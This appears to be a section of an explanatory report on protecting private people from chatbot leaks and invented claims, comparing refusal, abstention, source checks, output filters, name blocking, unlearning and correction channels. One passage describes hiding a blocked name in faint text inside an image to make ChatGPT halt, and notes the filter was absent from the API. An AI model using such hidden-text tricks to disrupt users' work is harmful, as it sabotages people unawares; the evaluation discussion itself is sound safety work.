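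Some abstentions also have little to do with uncertainty. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) gave models true-or-false and multiple-choice questions with an extra option, "Unknown". When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with random words such as "Triangular", the models chose the extra option just as often. So a high abstention rate for private people is more convincing evidence of uncertainty if the same model answers questions about well-documented people.

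### Cited sources and checks on the output

Another safeguard is to let the chatbot state something about a person only if it can link to a page that supports it. That would stop the hepatitis claim, since no page contains it. But if the brother's post is still online, the chatbot can still leak its contents, and the link leads the neighbour to the post. The developer also has to limit the chatbot's sources, or it may cite data brokers, as Grok did. For questions about a dentist, the permitted sources might be the register of licensed dentists, the practice's own website and established news outlets.

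A citation that the model writes from memory is unreliable until checked. 404 Media's *not just david mayer chatgpt breaks when asked about two law professors* quotes the law professor Jonathan Turley on an accusation of sexual harassment that ChatGPT invented in 2023. ChatGPT cited a *Washington Post* article that never existed and made up a quotation from it. A separate program should therefore open each cited page and check that it exists, that it concerns the right person and that it supports the claim. The last check matters because Copilot had real articles to draw on when it falsely accused the court reporter Martin Bernklau of the crimes he had covered.

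A check on the finished answer can catch what the earlier safeguards let through. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that developers can download and adapt. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026), it helps users find and redact details such as names and bank account numbers. A detector of this type can redact a phone number without knowing whether it is genuine, which is useful because an invented number may belong to a stranger like Fernando, the Spanish engineer. It works less well for facts in ordinary words. If a user asks about Varnholt and the chatbot writes "She has hepatitis B", the user knows who "she" is, but the answer contains no name or number to redact.

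To stop false claims, the developer needs a second kind of check, one that finds statements about a person's crimes, health or sex life and blocks them unless a source supports them. Such a check will also block some harmless answers. Suppose that 1,000 of a million answers about people contain an unsupported damaging claim, and that the check catches 95 percent of them but also blocks 1 percent of the harmless answers. It will block 950 bad answers and 9,990 harmless ones, and miss 50 bad ones. That tradeoff seems acceptable for a question about a dentist's health. For a historian asking about convicted politicians, the check would have to be much better at recognising supported claims.

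### The names ChatGPT would not write

OpenAI once used a much cruder output check. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". It did the same for Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza (Willison, 2024). A report reproduced in the AI Incident Database attributes this to a hard-coded filter that, regardless of context, stopped the model's output before it reached the user.

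Several of the six, including Hood and Turley, had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. Scorza sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority. According to Mind Matters, OpenAI confirmed that its internal privacy tools had flagged the name David Mayer and added that ChatGPT may withhold information about certain people to protect their privacy.

Such a filter is a very effective defence against both leaks and inventions about one person, because it stops the answer from appearing. But it only checks for the name, so it affected everyone called David Mayer. A David Mayer who wanted ChatGPT to improve his CV or summarise a letter addressed to him could not get a complete answer if it included his name. If OpenAI had blocked "Ilse Varnholt" to protect the dentist, ChatGPT would also have been unable to name the accountant Ilse Varnholt. An answer that called the dentist "the town's only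 dentist" instead would have passed the filter.

Outsiders could also use the filter to interrupt other people's work. Kowatek's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* describes how Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type in a picture of an equation. ChatGPT stopped when it reached the name, and a user who missed the faint text would not have known why.

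The block also did not keep anyone out of the public eye. Reddit users speculated that it protected David Mayer de Rothschild, but Kowatek reports no evidence for this. OpenAI soon lifted the block on "David Mayer".

The filter affected only the ChatGPT apps, and OpenAI's API still produced all six names. An evaluator who tested only the app would have concluded that the model gave no false answers about Hood, and would have missed the safeguard by testing only the API. Testing both is best, because the difference shows how much of the protection comes from the filter and how much from the model.

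### Silence or invention after removal

Developers can also try to remove information a model has already learned, which researchers call *unlearning*. They train the model further on examples chosen to weaken its recall of particular facts while preserving everything else. The usual goal is a model that behaves as if the person's data had never been in its training set.

That goal makes sense for privacy, but it can leave the model inventing things, because models with no information about a person often do. Unlearning researchers sometimes treat this as success. *FAME* (2025), a test with fictional actors, compares each altered model with one retrained from scratch without the data. The retrained model gives wrong answers about the missing actors, "as expected". *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the usual scoring accepts false answers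 about forgotten people because the comparison model may also produce them. The grading instructions in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) even tell the judge model that invented information about the forgotten person is appropriate.

On that standard, a model that replaces Varnholt's slipped disc with hepatitis B has passed. She would disagree.

Other researchers set a stricter target. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) argues that when a well-behaved chatbot has really lost a fact, its most likely reply should be that it can't answer. *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies models that identify people in pictures. It counts naming the right person as failed removal and confidently naming the wrong person as a hallucination. An evaluator could easily use the same two counts for text.

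Whether a model declines to answer or invents something depends largely on what the developer trains it to write in place of the removed fact. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) drew its replacement answers from a pool of 100 ways of declining, and in its published examples the model then declined questions about fictitious people it had previously described in detail. *Confess What You Know* (2026) shows that a small change in method can lead to a false claim. The researchers asked about a fictitious author whom the training data described as part of the LGBTQ+ community. Two existing methods left the fact in place. The researchers' own method produced an expression of uncertainty, but without one of its components it produced a wrong personal attribute. This result comes from a single question, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

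The evidence on real people is also worrying. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) tested two methods of removing facts about US senators from four models with up to 13 billion parameters. The first retrained the model to continue questions about the senators with generic text. The second trained it directly to make the original text less likely. Before removal, 55.5 percent of the largest model's answers were factually correct. This fell only to 50.6 percent with the first method, and to 29.4 percent with the second.

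Direct suppression also increased hallucinations, most often on questions that named many closely connected people and events, which also lost the most correct answers. Shah and colleagues describe these hallucinations as confident fabrications, but they include incoherent text and material unrelated to the senators in that category and put plausible but incorrect statements in a separate one. Some of the increase may therefore be gibberish, which wouldn't damage anyone's reputation.

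The result also may not hold for private people. Few facts connect Varnholt to anyone else in the training data, so direct suppression might disturb answers about her less than answers about a senator. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and that real removal requests arrive one after another. A method that works for a single request on a small model may damage a large model after many requests.

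*LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes a trade-off in which removing facts from a model too aggressively harms its other abilities, but being too cautious leads it to fill the gap with new fabrications. The obvious remedy is to also train the model to reply "I'm not sure." Removal still can't prevent a lucky guess that a dentist has back trouble, because that would require removing what the model has learned about dentists in general. A chatbot with live search can also look up the deleted fact.

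### When a lower probability protects nobody

Researchers often test whether a method hides personal data by measuring how much it lowers the probability a model assigns to the correct detail. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) shows why that isn't enough. The team trained three models on invented clinical notes that ended with a name, a patient number, a phone number and an email address. They used sparse autoencoders to find internal components that seemed to carry these details, and reversed the components' effect.

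The researchers tested interventions on 36 combinations of model, layer and type of detail. Seventeen looked successful when judged only by the probability of the correct detail. The researchers then compared each intervention with an equally strong push in a random direction, and checked whether the correct detail had also dropped in the model's ranking of possible continuations. To pass, an intervention had to lower both the probability and the ranking, each at least five times as much as the random push did. Only one of the 36 passed. In one layer of the model Gemma, the random push lowered the probability more than the intervention did for all four types of detail.

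Making the correct tokens less likely may not prevent a leak if they still rank first. Suppose a model writes Varnholt's phone number as eight tokens and gives each correct token a probability of 90 percent. The whole number then appears in 43 percent of attempts. A drop just large enough to count as a success on probability alone would bring each token down to about 67 percent and the whole number to 4 percent, roughly a tenfold reduction. Every correct token would still be the most likely one, so a model that always chooses the likeliest token would write the number every time. If the model instead chooses at random according to the probabilities, someone who asks 66 times would still have a 93 percent chance of seeing the number.

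The random push matters because any strong disturbance can make a model worse at producing a phone number, along with much else. The one intervention that passed changed scores on three tests of medical and general knowledge by at most one point, while two that failed lowered scores by 12 to 34 points.

The success rate of one in 36 probably understates how well suppression can work. In a further check, Lee and colleagues found clear signs that all three models had memorized email addresses, but largely none for phone numbers and patient numbers. Suppression can have little effect on data that a model has barely memorized. Oddly, the one success was for names in a Llama model, where the check also found no sign of memorization. The study is therefore stronger evidence against the usual measurement than against suppression itself. All three models were also small, with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

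None of the study's criteria covers what a model writes in place of the hidden detail. If Varnholt's number becomes less likely, other digits become more likely, and they may form somebody else's number. An evaluator should generate complete answers, count how many contain the real number, and classify the rest as refusals, abstentions or invented numbers.

### Corrections

No combination of safeguards will catch everything, so people need a way to report what gets through. Someone reporting a false claim shouldn't have to reveal more than necessary. Varnholt, for example, should be able to report that the hepatitis claim is false without sending the developer her medical file. Leaks need a different reporting process because there is nothing to correct, and the only useful response is to stop the disclosure.

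*Generative Model Unlearning* (2025), a survey, describes two ways a fix can go wrong. If the developer only blocks the false answer, the model may start declining related questions it could answer truthfully, such as when Varnholt's practice opens. If the developer only adds the correct fact, the old falsehood may come back when the model combines several pieces of information. For example, the model might correctly say that Varnholt has no infectious disease but still list her among dentists who should stop treating patients.

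The developer should therefore keep each reported question and test every new version of the model on it and some related questions. Where possible, it should store a neutral description of the false claim. It should also keep the reports out of future training data, because otherwise they would introduce text that mentions "Varnholt" and "hepatitis" together for the first time.

A correction channel works only after someone has noticed the damage. It also doesn't prevent new false claims, since the model could invent a tuberculosis diagnosis for Varnholt after she reports an invented hepatitis diagnosis. Preventing such claims requires the model to stop guessing about her health.

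### How the safeguards compare

| Safeguard | What it does for leaks | What it does for false claims | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Holds them back while it works | Holds them back while it works | Exposes whatever the model would otherwise write |
| Training to abstain | Little, since well-stored facts pass the threshold | Prevents many if confidence is calibrated for little-known people | Stereotypes and half-known names look like knowledge |
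| Answering only from cited sources | Little if the fact is online, and the link may spread it | Prevents claims that no page supports | Namesakes, old pages and misread reports |
| Checking outputs before release | Catches numbers and addresses, but misses many facts in ordinary words | Catches damaging claims if it compares them with sources | False alarms, and gaps where the check doesn't run |
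| Blocking names | Stops answers that contain the name | Stops answers that contain the name | Silences namesakes and harmless answers |
| Removing information from the model | Can weaken stored facts, but not search results | Can remove a learned falsehood, but may cause new inventions | Partial removal, damage to other abilities |
| A channel for corrections | Stops repetition after a report | Stops repetition of the reported claim | Depends on somebody noticing, and the claim may return in another form |

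For a public chatbot, the most sensible combination seems to be refusal, backed by training the model to say when it doesn't know, plus a source check for any statement about a named person's crimes or health. Such a statement then has to pass three safeguards that fail for partly different reasons. Removing a fact from the model is worth adding when tests have shown that the model stored it, and blocking a name is best kept for emergencies, with an end date. A company that only needs a chatbot to find dentists' opening hours can simply restrict it to the register and the practices' websites.

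### The minimum report

The number of failed refusals is not enough to judge any of these safeguards. The hypothetical example below shows the minimum an evaluator should publish. It uses 1,000 volunteers and 1,000 matched control names, with one question about a medical condition for each volunteer. The model refused 820 of the questions about volunteers, abstained on 60 and answered 120.

| Figure | Result | How the evaluator gets it |
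|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rate | 12% (120 of 1,000) | Count answers that appear to reveal a condition |
| Truth rate | 15% (18 of 120), or up to 25% if all 12 unverifiable answers are true | Ask the volunteers |
| Guess rate | 10% (11 of 110 answers about control names) | Compare each answer about a control name with the matching volunteer's condition |
| Source, where known | Three answers from web pages, two probably from training data, the rest unknown | Repeat the questions with search and memory off, and open the links |
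| False claims | 90, of which 25 are severe | Count them, then grade them by a scale fixed in advance |

The disclosure rate alone suggests 120 leaks. Correcting the truth rate for guessing lowers the estimate to about seven, with a margin of error from zero to about 18. Tracing found a probable source for five. False claims are much more numerous and their count is far less uncertain, so this developer should probably work on abstention before spending money on removal.

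Claims should be graded by severity, because a wrong allergy shouldn't count the same as a wrong HIV diagnosis. Three grades are probably enough: claims that would embarrass nobody, claims that could make someone lose money, time or a friendship, and claims that could make them lose their job, safety or freedom. Two people should grade each claim separately, without knowing which model produced it. They should also note when a false claim is true of a namesake, or when a wrong phone number reaches a stranger.

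The evaluator should also state the model version and date, whether the test used the app or the programming interface, whether search and memory were on, and how many attempts each person got. Giving every figure both per 1,000 questions and per 100 answers makes two safeguards easier to compare. Stronger refusal lowers the number of false claims per 1,000 questions even if every answer that gets through is invented. Better abstention lowers the number per 100 answers as well.
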